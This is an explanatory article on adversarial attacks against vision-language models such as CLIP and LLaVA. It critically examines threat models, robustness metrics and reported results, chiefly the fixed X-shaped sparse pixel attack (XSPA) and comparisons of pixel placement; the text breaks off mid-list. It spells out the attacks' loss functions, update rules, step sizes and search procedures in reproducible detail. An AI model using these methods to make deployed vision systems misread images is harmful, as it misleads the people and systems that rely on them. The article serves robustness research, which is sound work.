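# Can fixed, simple image perturbations fool vision-language models, and what do restricted attacks say about robustness?

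## What is a restricted attacker, and what does it mean to fool a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that takes both images and text. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, which is enough to sort photographs into categories. Others write text about a picture, such as a caption or the answer to a question. As with older image classifiers, an attacker can alter a picture so that either kind of VLM gives a wrong output while a person still recognises what the picture shows. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation.

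Attackers in this research often have a lot of freedom, such as being allowed to change every pixel slightly. A restricted attacker has less, and may be allowed to change only certain pixels or only the lighting of the scene. Changing a small, preset group of pixels can be enough to fool an image encoder without defences. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed about 1% of the pixels, all on two crossing diagonal lines, and cut one encoder's accuracy from 97% to 30%. This result does not show that their attack is stronger than others or measure how robust the encoder is overall.

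### How a VLM processes an image

Many attacks on VLMs start from CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and adjusts the networks so that the N true pairs get similar vectors and the N² − N false pairs get dissimilar ones. Training measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, called cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

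This training never mentions a list of categories, yet it yields a classifier. The user writes down the candidate labels, puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and encodes the sentences. If s_k is the cosine similarity between the image vector and the vector of label k, a formula called the softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

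The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. The temperature τ is learned in training and sets how sharply the formula separates the labels. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. This is called zero-shot classification.

The margins between labels can be narrow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a picture of a dog has similarity 0.28 to the dog sentence, 0.25 to the cat sentence and 0.20 to the truck sentence, and 1/τ is 100, the highest value CLIP's training permits. The softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If an attacker moves the image vector so that its similarity to the dog sentence falls to 0.25 and its similarity to the cat sentence rises to 0.27, "cat" gets 88%. But if "dog" and "truck" were the only labels,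 the same altered picture would still be classified as a dog, at 99%. Whether an attack has fooled a CLIP-style encoder therefore depends partly on which labels the experimenter included.

Systems that write text usually attach a language model to an encoder of this kind. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the open-source system LLaVA from CLIP's image encoder and a language model called Vicuna. The encoder produces a grid of vectors for different parts of the picture, and a projection matrix converts each one to the size of the vectors that Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna then generates an answer from these "visual tokens" and the user's question. Training first fitted only the projection, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then the projection and the language model together, with the encoder frozen throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of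 the field, still presents this design as the minimal template. A survey of attacks by Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, lists BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo with the same three parts, but with more elaborate connectors in place of the projection matrix.

This layout helps attackers because the encoder is often public and many systems share it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes its attack using only the vision encoder, and in its main example the complete system mistakes a military tank for an ambulance. Other attacks may not transfer as well. CLIP classification uses one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives the grid, and a perturbation that shifts the vector may shift the grid less. Success is also harder to judge, since a caption has no list of labels to check against. Hu and colleagues,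 for example, have GPT-4 grade the captions and answers.

### The threat model

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handled correctly. The broad definition sets no limits on the attacker, and an attacker without limits can always succeed, for example by pasting a picture of a cat over the dog in a photo.

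Researchers therefore state a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise treats attack success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model.

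For images, an attacker's capabilities are a set of permitted changes, which the rest of this section calls A. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of such sets. In the strictest, the altered image must look identical to the original. A looser set allows any change that preserves the content. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will not mind as long as they can follow the fight. In the loosest, the attacker may submit any image. A restricted attacker here is one whose A is narrow and fixed before the attack begins.

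Knowledge of the model also varies:

- With **white-box access** the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel.
- With **query access** the attacker can only submit images and look at what comes back. That may be a full set of probabilities or just the top label, and the number of attempts may be limited.
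- In a **transfer attack** the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the real target.

Dai and colleagues call both query attacks and surrogate attacks "black-box", and use "grey-box" for attackers with partial knowledge. The boundary is less clear for VLMs, because a captioning system may contain the same encoder the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Transferring the attack is then a much smaller step than "black-box" suggests. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access when testing a defence, following the old security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

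### Measuring the size of a change

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. The usual way to limit an attacker is to cap the size of the difference between the original list and the altered one. Three measures of that size, called norms, are common. L0 is the number of values that changed, though strictly speaking it is not a norm. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The table applies all three to an image with only ten values.

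| Change to the ten-value image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three values change, by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All ten values change, by 0.01 each | 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first change is smaller by L0 and much larger by the other two, so "a small perturbation" is ambiguous unless the author names the norm. In colour images, each pixel holds three values, and a paper may count either pixels or values. An attack can also obey several limits at once. Hu and colleagues change only a fixed set of 1,532 pixels and also apply an L∞ cap, which is 0.25 in their controlled comparisons.

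Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They also think that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, but that a model that withstands norm-bounded changes may still fail under realistic ones.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Ordinary accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. For a permitted set A, let R(A) be the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change in A:

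R(A) = (number of images x for which f(a(x)) is the true label for all a in A) / (number of images)

Here f is the model and a(x) is the image after change a. One bad change is enough to disqualify an image. An attacker searches for such a change on purpose, while random testing can easily miss it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that fault.

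Computing R(A) exactly would mean checking every permitted change, and even a tiny image can have a huge number of them. If each value in the ten-value image has 256 possible levels and the attacker changes exactly three values, there are 120 ways to pick the three and 255³ ways to alter them, which gives about two billion altered images. Real photographs have hundreds of thousands of values, so they allow far more.

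So researchers run an attack, which is a search through A, and count the correctly classified images for which it finds no misleading change. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and the attack finds a misleading change for 50 of the 90. Then R(A) is at most 40%. It may well be lower, because a better search of A might find misleading changes for some of the other 40 photographs. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label. Such proofs exist for some models and small norm limits, but they often require too much computation even for networks of modest size.

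The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal. Let C be the classifier, y the true label and x′ the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. This notation follows *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so on the same altered images the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate.

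Papers calculate attack success rates over different sets of images. Many count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that some do not. Hu and colleagues count all 300 of their test images. They report a 52.33-point drop in accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP encoder and an untargeted success rate of 59.33%. The seven-point gap equals the encoder's error rate on clean images, so the success rate includes errors that the attack did not cause. This inflates the success rate modestly here, but would inflate it much more on a harder test set, where the encoder misclassifies more clean images.

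### Three meanings of "fixed"

In a fixed-support attack, the set of pixels that may change, called the support, is the same for every image, but the attacker can choose new values for those pixels each time. Hu and colleagues, for example, place crossing lines in the same position on every image and use an optimiser to choose their colours for each one. The lines cover 1,532 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker still sets 4,596 numbers per image.

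Other attacks fix the form of the change and vary a few parameters. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) add virtual lamps to a photograph, each described by two coordinates, an intensity and a radius. Three lamps are described by twelve numbers, but they can alter the brightness of the whole picture.

A perturbation is fixed in the strictest sense when its values are identical on every image. This is called a universal perturbation, and *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to compute one that works across images and tasks. The attacker computes the perturbation in advance, without needing to see the image it will be applied to. But the attacker can still have a very large number of values to choose. A perturbation that covers a colour image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 values.

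An attack can therefore be very restricted in one of these ways and quite free in another, and the success of one kind of fixed attack is not evidence that the other kinds would work.

### What "unrestricted" means

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, proposed the term "unrestricted" for attacks without a norm limit. Under their definition, any realistic image qualifies if people and the classifier disagree about its label, even if it isn't an altered copy of another image. They used an image generator to produce handwritten digits from scratch, aiming to fool a classifier with a mathematical certificate against small perturbations. The classifier misclassified all the digits they kept, while human raters recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of them. They note that the certificate remains valid because it never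 covered this threat model.

Later attacks mostly start from an existing photograph. Those in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) make changes that are large in norm but are meant to keep it looking natural. The method in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (2021) warps an image according to the positions of just three points, so its "unrestricted" attacker has far fewer numbers to choose than one who recolours two lines.

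A condition on how people see the image replaces the norm limit. The image must keep its meaning, and it should usually also look unmodified. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) turn this into a testable definition in *SCOOTER*. Human raters must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must mislabel it after labelling the original correctly, and the raters' average score for "looks modified" must be within a small tolerance of the score for real images. They tested six published attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours and three use image-generating diffusion models. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified.

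## How does an attack confined to a fixed X work, and what did it achieve?

The X-shaped Sparse Pixel Attack (XSPA) of Hu and colleagues changes pixels only along two crossing lines, which gives the attacker much less choice over where to change a picture than these unrestricted attacks do. They set the shape in advance so that the search could not concentrate on the parts of a picture that matter most to the model. They wanted to find out how freely an attacker needs to choose where to make changes.

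The attacker uses gradients from a CLIP-style encoder to colour the lines for each image. XSPA is therefore a white-box attack on that encoder, and a pattern computed for one photograph isn't meant to work on another. The March 2026 version of the paper and its August 2026 revision differ in some settings and results.

### The mask

A crossing point, two angles, a length and a width define the X. The length is a proportion of the image's shorter side. A program draws the two centre lines pixel by pixel and then thickens them to produce a mask M, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel on the X and a 0 everywhere else. On an image of 384 by 384 pixels, the revision's mask covers 1,532 of the 147,456 pixels, or 1.04%.

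The altered image is then

x_adv = clip(x + M ⊙ δ, 0, 1)

Here x is the original image, δ holds a proposed change for every colour value, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the product is 0 and the pixel keeps its colour. Clip replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. For example, if a pixel on the X has a red value of 0.90 and the attacker proposes a change of 0.20, the sum is 1.10, which clip reduces to 1.00.

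In the revision's controlled tests, XSPA can change each colour value by at most 0.25 (the L∞ cap, ε), or about 64 steps on the usual 256-level scale. The average change over the whole picture is only 0.0018 per colour value, because about 99% of the pixels are unchanged. On the lines alone, the average change works out at about 0.17, so the attack uses most of its allowance there.

### The loss

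To choose δ, the attacker minimises a loss, a single number that is lower the better the attack is going. It has four parts, and each λ is a weight:

L = λ_clip L_clip + λ_tar L_tar + λ_src L_src + L_smooth

The first part, L_clip, concerns the label. Let z_k be the similarity between the altered image and label k, divided by the temperature τ, and let y be the true label. For an untargeted attack,

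L_clip = z_y − (the largest z_k among the wrong labels)

This is the margin by which the true label leads. For the invented dog picture in the previous section, it is 100 × (0.28 − 0.25) = 3 before the attack and 100 × (0.25 − 0.27) = −2 afterwards. A negative margin means the encoder misclassifies the image. For a targeted attack, L_clip is instead −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the wrong label that the attacker chose. L_clip approaches 0 as p_t approaches 1.

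A captioning system has no list of labels, so the next two parts, L_tar and L_src, use a wider range of text. The attacker prepares one pool of labels, captions and answers to questions about the false content, and a similar pool about what the picture really shows. L_tar is the negative of the average similarity between the altered image and the false texts, and L_src is the average similarity between the altered image and the true ones. Minimising both moves the image vector towards the false texts and away from the true ones.

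These two parts are simpler than they look. Write v for the image vector, t̄ for the average of the false text vectors and s̄ for the average of the true ones. All the individual vectors have length one, so cosine similarity is just a dot product, and

λ_tar L_tar + λ_src L_src = −v · (λ_tar t̄ − λ_src s̄)

The loss uses only the averages of the attacker's captions and answers, so together they specify one direction in which to push the image vector, no matter how many the attacker writes.

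The last part, L_smooth, is a weighted sum of two penalties, the average squared size of the changes on the X and the average squared difference between the changes to neighbouring pixels along each line. If three neighbours all get a change of 0.2 to their red value, the second penalty is zero for red. If they get 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, it is 0.16. All the weights switch once during a run, so that early iterations emphasise the label and later ones put more weight on the text pools.

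In the March version, the smoothness penalties made the attack more successful, which is surprising because they pull against the other terms. With both penalties, the attack succeeded on 70.00% of images on an encoder called OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, compared with 59.33% without the size penalty and 55.67% without the line penalty. Hu and colleagues conclude that the penalties stabilise the search. However, the penalties barely affected the smoothness they were meant to control. The paper's measure of roughness along the lines was 0.209 with both penalties and 0.216 without the line penalty.

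Dropping a penalty does not rule out any permitted change, so the weaker versions could have produced every misleading colouring that the full attack found, but they missed many of them. The full attack may have missed others in the same way, so its success rate may understate how often a misleading colouring exists.

### The search for colours

The search starts from some δ and improves it step by step. Each iteration consists of three updates:

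g = gradient of L(D(x_adv)) with respect to δ

m ← μ m + g / mean(|g|)

δ ← M ⊙ clip(δ − α sign(m), −ε, ε)

In the first line, D resizes the altered image by a random amount and pads it. The colours must therefore work on slightly different versions of the picture, so they are less likely to depend on quirks of one encoder.

The second line adds momentum. At each step, the attacker shrinks a running total m of past gradients by a factor μ and adds the new gradient, which is divided by its mean absolute value to put all iterations on the same scale. The running total evens out the noise that random resizing adds to individual gradients.

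The third line uses only the sign of m, so every value on the X moves up or down by the same amount, the step size α. The clip operation then brings any value past the cap back to it, and multiplication by M, a projection, keeps the attack on the X by setting everything else to zero. With the revision's step size of 0.03, a value that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches the cap of 0.25 at the ninth step. In the remaining steps, it can still change direction as its neighbours change.

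In the revision's tests, 100 iterations took about 12 seconds per image, so 300 images take roughly an hour. Hu and colleagues ran all their experiments on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Getting the necessary access is harder than running the attack, because the attacker needs the encoder's weights, must have the picture before the model processes it, and must be able to set exact pixel values in the file.

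### The main classification test

The main test follows a protocol from the lighting-attack paper by Liu and colleagues. They chose 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object categories. The photographs cover 30 of those categories, and each shows a clear instance of its object. All 80 category names are candidate labels.

Hu and colleagues ran XSPA for 200 iterations per image against four encoders. All four are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together. The letter in each encoder's name gives its size, from B (smallest) through L to G (largest), and the number gives the patch width in pixels. The table shows the revision's results.

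| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under XSPA | Drop in points | Drop as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.00% | 67.00 | 69% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.67% | 52.33 | 56% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.67% | 37.33 | 38% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.71% | 34.29 | 35% |

Every encoder lost more than a third of its accuracy, so an attacker who cannot choose which pixels to change can still do a lot of damage. In a later test with the same number of pixels, an attack that chose its own pixels was more effective.

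The encoders differ widely. With 300 images, sampling error is about five or six points either way, so the difference between Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP could be chance. The 20-point gap between OpenAI's encoder and Meta-CLIP is much too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues suggested from their lighting attack that larger models might be slightly more resilient. The smallest network did fare worst here and the largest fared best, but size can't explain the gap between OpenAI's encoder and Meta-CLIP, because both are ViT-L/14 networks.

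It is less clear whether the table measures white-box attacks or transfer between encoders. Hu and colleagues describe XSPA as an attack computed on one surrogate encoder and then transferred to other models, for tasks that include classification, but they do not say whether they computed a separate attack for each encoder in the table. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, distorts images with simulated fabric wrinkles and fits the wrinkles to each encoder independently. It uses the same four encoders and a matching set of 300 COCO images. If XSPA followed the same procedure, all four rows are white-box results and the table contains no evidence of transfer between encoders. If it did not, the attack is more impressive than white-box results would be, at least on the encoders the attacker could not access.

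A smaller concern is that the clean accuracies for all four encoders are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2025. The drops in the table are therefore most reliable if both teams used the same 300 photographs.

The scoring can also count an attack as a success when the model's new answer names something in the picture, because COCO photographs often show several objects and the test accepts only one label per image. For example, if a photograph labelled "dog" also shows a couch, changing the answer from "dog" to "couch" counts as a success. Choosing images with a clear main object makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out. Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem if the attacker picks a label for something that is not in the picture.

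GPT-4o was the only judge of how natural the altered images looked in the main test. On a four-point scale, it gave the clean photographs an average of 3.65 and the XSPA images between 2.71 and 2.89, depending on the encoder. The paper's title includes the word "imperceptible", but the revision's appendix does not treat attack success as evidence of imperceptibility and reports no study with human viewers. This caution seems right, given the size of the colour changes on the lines.

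### Success rates on COCO and ImageNet

XSPA's success rates on COCO include images that the encoder misclassified before the attack, which adds two to seven points depending on which of the four encoders is tested. *When Surfaces Lie*, by the same team, counts only images whose predicted label changes, so an image that keeps the same wrong label is not a success.

The revision also tests XSPA on other collections, including ImageNet, where the definition of success could matter much more. OpenCLIP, the open-source project behind the first encoder in the table, reports that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classifies 75.5% of ImageNet images correctly without any attack. Under the COCO definition, an attacker who did nothing would therefore have a 24.5% success rate on ImageNet, compared with 7% on COCO for the same encoder.

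An invented figure shows how much depends on this. Suppose an attack on that encoder has a reported success rate of 70% on ImageNet:

- If the rate covers all images, accuracy under attack is 30%, a drop of 45.5 points. More than a third of the successes are images that the encoder would have misclassified anyway.
- If the rate covers only images that the encoder classified correctly beforehand, accuracy under attack is 70% lower than 75.5%, or about 23%. That is a drop of about 53 points, and the attack caused all of it.

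Hu and colleagues do not say which images their ImageNet rates cover. They describe the additional sets as having 1,000 images each, so every rate over a full set should be a multiple of 0.1%, but eleven of the twelve published rates are not. The rates must therefore come from a different number of images or from an average of several runs, and they do not say which.

The labels also differ. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are closely related, such as breeds of terrier, whereas COCO puts all dogs under one label. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the model mistake one terrier breed for another, so equal success rates on the two collections would not mean equally serious errors, even with identical counting rules. Until the counting rule is known, the ImageNet figures support the claim that XSPA also causes errors outside COCO, but not a precise estimate of how many.

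### Differences between the two versions

The March version and the August revision describe different images and different masks, yet most of the headline accuracies are the same.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 384 × 384 |
| Share of pixels on the X | 1.76% | 1.04% |
| Number of pixels on the X | about 883 (calculated from the share) | 1,532 |
| Accuracy under attack, OpenCLIP | 30.00% | 30.00% |
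| Accuracy under attack, OpenAI CLIP | 40.67% | 40.67% |
| Accuracy under attack, Meta-CLIP | 60.67% | 60.67% |
| Accuracy under attack, EVA-CLIP | 60.33% | 63.71% |

In the revision, the attacker controls a smaller percentage of the image but over 70% more pixels, so the attack is not more restricted. The number of pixels on a line grows with the image's side length, while the total number of pixels grows with its square. An X of unchanged thickness that covers 1.76% of the smaller image would therefore cover about 1.03% of the larger one, close to the 1.04% in the revision.

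Despite the change in image size, three of the four accuracies are the same to two decimal places in both versions. On a set of 300 photographs, they correspond to 90 correct classifications for OpenCLIP, 122 for OpenAI's encoder and 182 for Meta-CLIP. The EVA-CLIP accuracy changed to 63.71%, which cannot come from 300 photographs, because 191 correct classifications give 63.67% and 192 give 64.00%.

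The largest discrepancy is in the OpenCLIP results. In the main test, XSPA has an untargeted success rate of 70% on this encoder after 200 iterations. The revision adds separate runs on the same encoder, also with 300 COCO images but with only 100 iterations. Hu and colleagues used three random seeds for these runs and got untargeted success rates of 86.67%, 86.67% and 87.00%. The rate varied by only a third of a point between seeds, so the choice of seed does not explain the 17-point gap from the main test.

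The shorter runs should, if anything, have done worse than the main test. In the March version, success rose with the number of iterations on all four encoders and levelled off only between about 150 and 200. The shorter runs also had a harder goal, because the attack had to produce a predefined wrong label for each image. It succeeded in 83% to 84% of cases, which is higher than the rate at which the main test produced any error.

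The higher figure is the one to use for robustness, because the most successful attack within the same limits gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. The best of the three shorter runs left 39 of the 300 photographs correctly classified. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 13% on this set against an attacker who controls these 1,532 pixels with a cap of 0.25. That is less than half of the 30% in the main table.

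## Does it matter which pixels the attacker may change?

The choice of pixels matters, but less than one might expect if the attacker can still choose their colours. When Hu and colleagues replaced the X with the same number of pixels picked separately for each photograph, targeted success rose from 83% to 94%. Location matters much more when the attacker must use a ready-made pattern.

### Attacks that search for their own pixels

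Attacks that change only a few pixels usually choose the positions as well as the colours. The best-known example is the one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), which searches jointly for five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its three colour values. In a 32 by 32 image, one pixel is about 0.1% of the picture.

Later attacks search differently. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) mentions Nam and Kil's (2023) exhaustive search for a single pixel and a method by Williams and Li (2023) that tries to keep both the number of changed pixels and the L2 size of the change small. SparseFool (2019) and Sparse-PGD (2025) also attack small sets of pixels.

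### Scattered pixels, lines and squares

Botocan and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the changed pixels matters. The attacker could change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered freely or kept together in a row, column, diagonal or square. They attacked four models that match images with texts (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 and GroupViT) and two ordinary image classifiers (ResNet-50 and VAN-base). For each model they selected 100 ImageNet images that it classified correctly, so the success rates exclude errors the model already made.

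The attacker in these tests has query access and sees the probability of every label. Like Su and colleagues, Botocan and colleagues used a search method called differential evolution. It starts with 300 random candidates, each a list of positions and colours, and builds new ones with the formula

new candidate = best candidate + 0.55 × (candidate a − candidate b)

Here a and b are two candidates picked at random. If the best candidate has a pixel in column 100, and a and b have theirs in columns 140 and 120, the new candidate's pixel goes in column 111. The method then mixes in some values from an older candidate and queries the model. For a targeted attack, a candidate's score is the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. The method keeps the best 300 of the 600 old and new candidates for the next round. One hundred rounds take up to 30,000 queries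 per image.

The table shows the most successful arrangement for each model when the attacker changed 16 pixels and aimed for a particular wrong label.

| Model | Best arrangement | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Square | 74% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Free | 68% |
| GroupViT | Free | over 55% |
| AltCLIP | Square | almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | Free | at most 45% |
| VAN-base | Free | about 25% |

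On CLIP, the attack's success rate rose from 50% with four free pixels to 68% with sixteen. With squares of the same sizes, it rose from 33% to 50%, so the attacker needed a square of sixteen pixels to match four free ones. With 100 images, each rate has a sampling error of up to ten points either way. The 18-point gap between free pixels and squares at sixteen pixels on CLIP is probably real, but the narrow lead of squares over free pixels on AltCLIP could easily be chance.

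When any wrong label counted as a success, changing a square of 4 by 4 pixels, or 0.019% of the picture, fooled ALIGN on 99% of the images.

It is surprising that squares beat free placement on ALIGN, because a square is one of the arrangements that the free attacker may choose. An unlimited search with free placement could never do worse, but this search was limited to 30,000 queries. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 48,841 places for a 4-by-4 square and roughly 10^62 ways to pick any 16 pixels. The free attacker has 80 numbers to set, compared with 50 for the square, whose position takes only two. The queries were evidently too few to find misleading arrangements that must have existed. A restriction can therefore raise an attack's measured success by steering the search towards good options, even though it shrinks the set of options.

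Botocan and colleagues also ran random versions of each attack, which used the same number of queries but did not learn from the results. These show how much of the success came from the arrangement alone. On ALIGN, random squares of 16 pixels misled the model on 85% of images when any wrong label counted as a success. On GroupViT, 16 random free pixels succeeded more often than an evolved row in the targeted test, by two percentage points. For most other combinations on the image-text models, evolution clearly raised the success rate, and the gain grew with the number of pixels.

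### Why the best arrangement might vary

Botocan and colleagues explain the success of free pixels by the way vision transformers cut a picture into patches. CLIP ViT-B/32 cuts it into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Sixteen scattered pixels can disturb sixteen tokens, while a 4-by-4 square can disturb at most four and lies inside a single patch in 84% of its possible positions.

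This explanation may be partly right, but it does not fit all the results. A row of 16 pixels can cross patch boundaries more easily than a square can, yet squares did better. Botocan and colleagues suggest that squares, which came second to free pixels, do well because they concentrate the change in one token. This is the opposite of the explanation for free pixels, which is that spreading the change helps. Both effects could exist, but the experiments do not measure them separately. Free placement also gives the attacker more positions to choose from, which would help even if the model had no tokens.

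Botocan and colleagues suggest that kernel size explains the result for ALIGN. Its image encoder is convolutional, which means it slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. They note that these kernels measure 3 by 3 pixels and that success rose by about ten points when the square grew from 2 by 2 to 3 by 3, whereas growing it to 4 by 4 added only about four. However, ResNet-50 is also convolutional, and free pixels worked best on it. ALIGN was the only convolutional model among the four that match images with texts, so the study cannot separate the effect of convolution from other features of ALIGN.

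The attacks also altered the image after preprocessing, when it had already been resized for the model. Botocan and colleagues did this to keep differences in preprocessing from affecting the comparison. An attacker who uploads an ordinary photograph would have less control, because shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels and can dilute a change to a single pixel. This would probably weaken changes to scattered pixels more than changes to a square.

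The experiment's main limitation for the question of fixed locations is that every attacker could choose which pixels to change in each image. Even the attacker who had to use a row could put it anywhere in the picture. The experiment measures how much keeping the pixels together weakens an attack, which is a different restriction from having to use the same pixels in every image.

### The X against pixels chosen for each image

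Hu and colleagues tested more directly how fixing the location affects the attack, by comparing XSPA with an attack they call saliency Top-k. Saliency Top-k computes the gradient of the attack's loss on the clean photograph and picks the 1,532 pixels where it is largest. It changes those pixels instead of the X, searching for colours as before. They took the 100-step XSPA runs on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 described in the previous section and repeated them with the chosen pixels, keeping the same 300 photographs, loss, cap and three random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds.

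| | Fixed X | Pixels chosen for each image | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 83.44% | 94.44% | 11.00 points | 7.78 to 14.44 |
| Untargeted success | 86.78% | 94.78% | 8.00 points | 5.00 to 11.11 |

The intervals come from resampling the photographs many times, keeping the three runs on each photograph together. This avoids treating 900 runs on 300 photographs as 900 independent photographs. Choosing the pixels also gave a statistically significant advantage with every seed.

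The 11-point gap is large as a share of the failures. Fixing the location roughly tripled the rate at which the attack failed to produce the target label, from under 6% with chosen pixels to about 17% with the X. The gap also couldn't have been much larger, since even if choosing the pixels had eliminated every failure, the difference from the X would have been under 17 points. Choosing the pixels could be worth more on an encoder where the X is less effective.

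A developer who tested only the X would conclude that the encoder's robust accuracy is at most 13%. But the best run with chosen pixels left only 5% of the photographs correctly classified, so robust accuracy is at most 5% against an attacker who may change any 1,532 pixels by up to 0.25.

Choosing the pixels takes little extra computation. XSPA already needs gradients, and Top-k uses one more gradient calculation to pick its pixels. The two attacks took almost the same time per image. An attacker with access to gradients therefore has no reason to keep to the X if the only aim is to mislead the model. Hu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and present the X as a controlled stress test, not as a stronger attack.

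The X might still be worthwhile if it were harder to see, but the measurements disagree about that.

| Measure of distortion | Less distortion means | Fixed X | Chosen pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, in decibels | higher | 34.17 | 34.60 |
| Mean absolute error | lower | 0.00180 | 0.00168 |
| SSIM | higher | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.065 | 0.086 |

The chosen pixels score better on PSNR and mean absolute error, which depend only on how much the colour values changed. The X scores better on SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and on LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. This is possibly because the X leaves most small regions of the picture untouched, whereas scattered pixels disturb more of them. None of the four measures shows whether a person would notice two straight lines across a photograph sooner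 than scattered specks.

### Moving and reshaping the X

Hu and colleagues also compared seven shapes, including the X, with 1,532 pixels each. The X had the highest untargeted success rate on all 300 photographs and on a held-out set of 240. This suggests that the X is a good choice among preset shapes, but it doesn't show that crossing lines have a special effect on VLMs. Seven shapes are a small sample, and the comparison is fair only if the other shapes were tuned as carefully as the X.

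Next, they changed one property of the X at a time. Moving its centre or changing its angles made little difference. Making the lines wider or placing their pixels closer together increased success sharply, but both changes also let the attacker alter more pixels. These results therefore show the expected benefit of a larger pixel budget, but provide little evidence about the effect of geometry.

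Choosing the pixels with Top-k helps, even though moving the centre of the X has little effect. This is probably because Hu and colleagues moved the X to the same new position in every photograph. A move that brings the lines closer to a dog in one picture may take them away from a bus in another, so the average hardly changes. Top-k picks different pixels for each photograph, so its gains do not cancel out in this way.

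### Trying every position for a patch

An experiment on ordinary image classifiers shows how large this difference between the average and best positions can be. It uses adversarial patches, compact blocks of altered pixels that an attacker can paste into a picture or print as a sticker. Some early patch attacks put the block in a preset place. Later ones searched for a good position using gradients or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

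Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took ready-made patches and varied only where they went. They moved each patch across ImageNet pictures in steps of two pixels and recorded the classifier's answer at every position. They also tested three simple ways to choose a position without consulting the classifier:

- a fixed position, for which they took the best of four preset offsets from the centre;
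- a random position;
- a guided position, where a separate segmentation model, which marks the objects in a picture, finds the place where the patch covers the most of an object.

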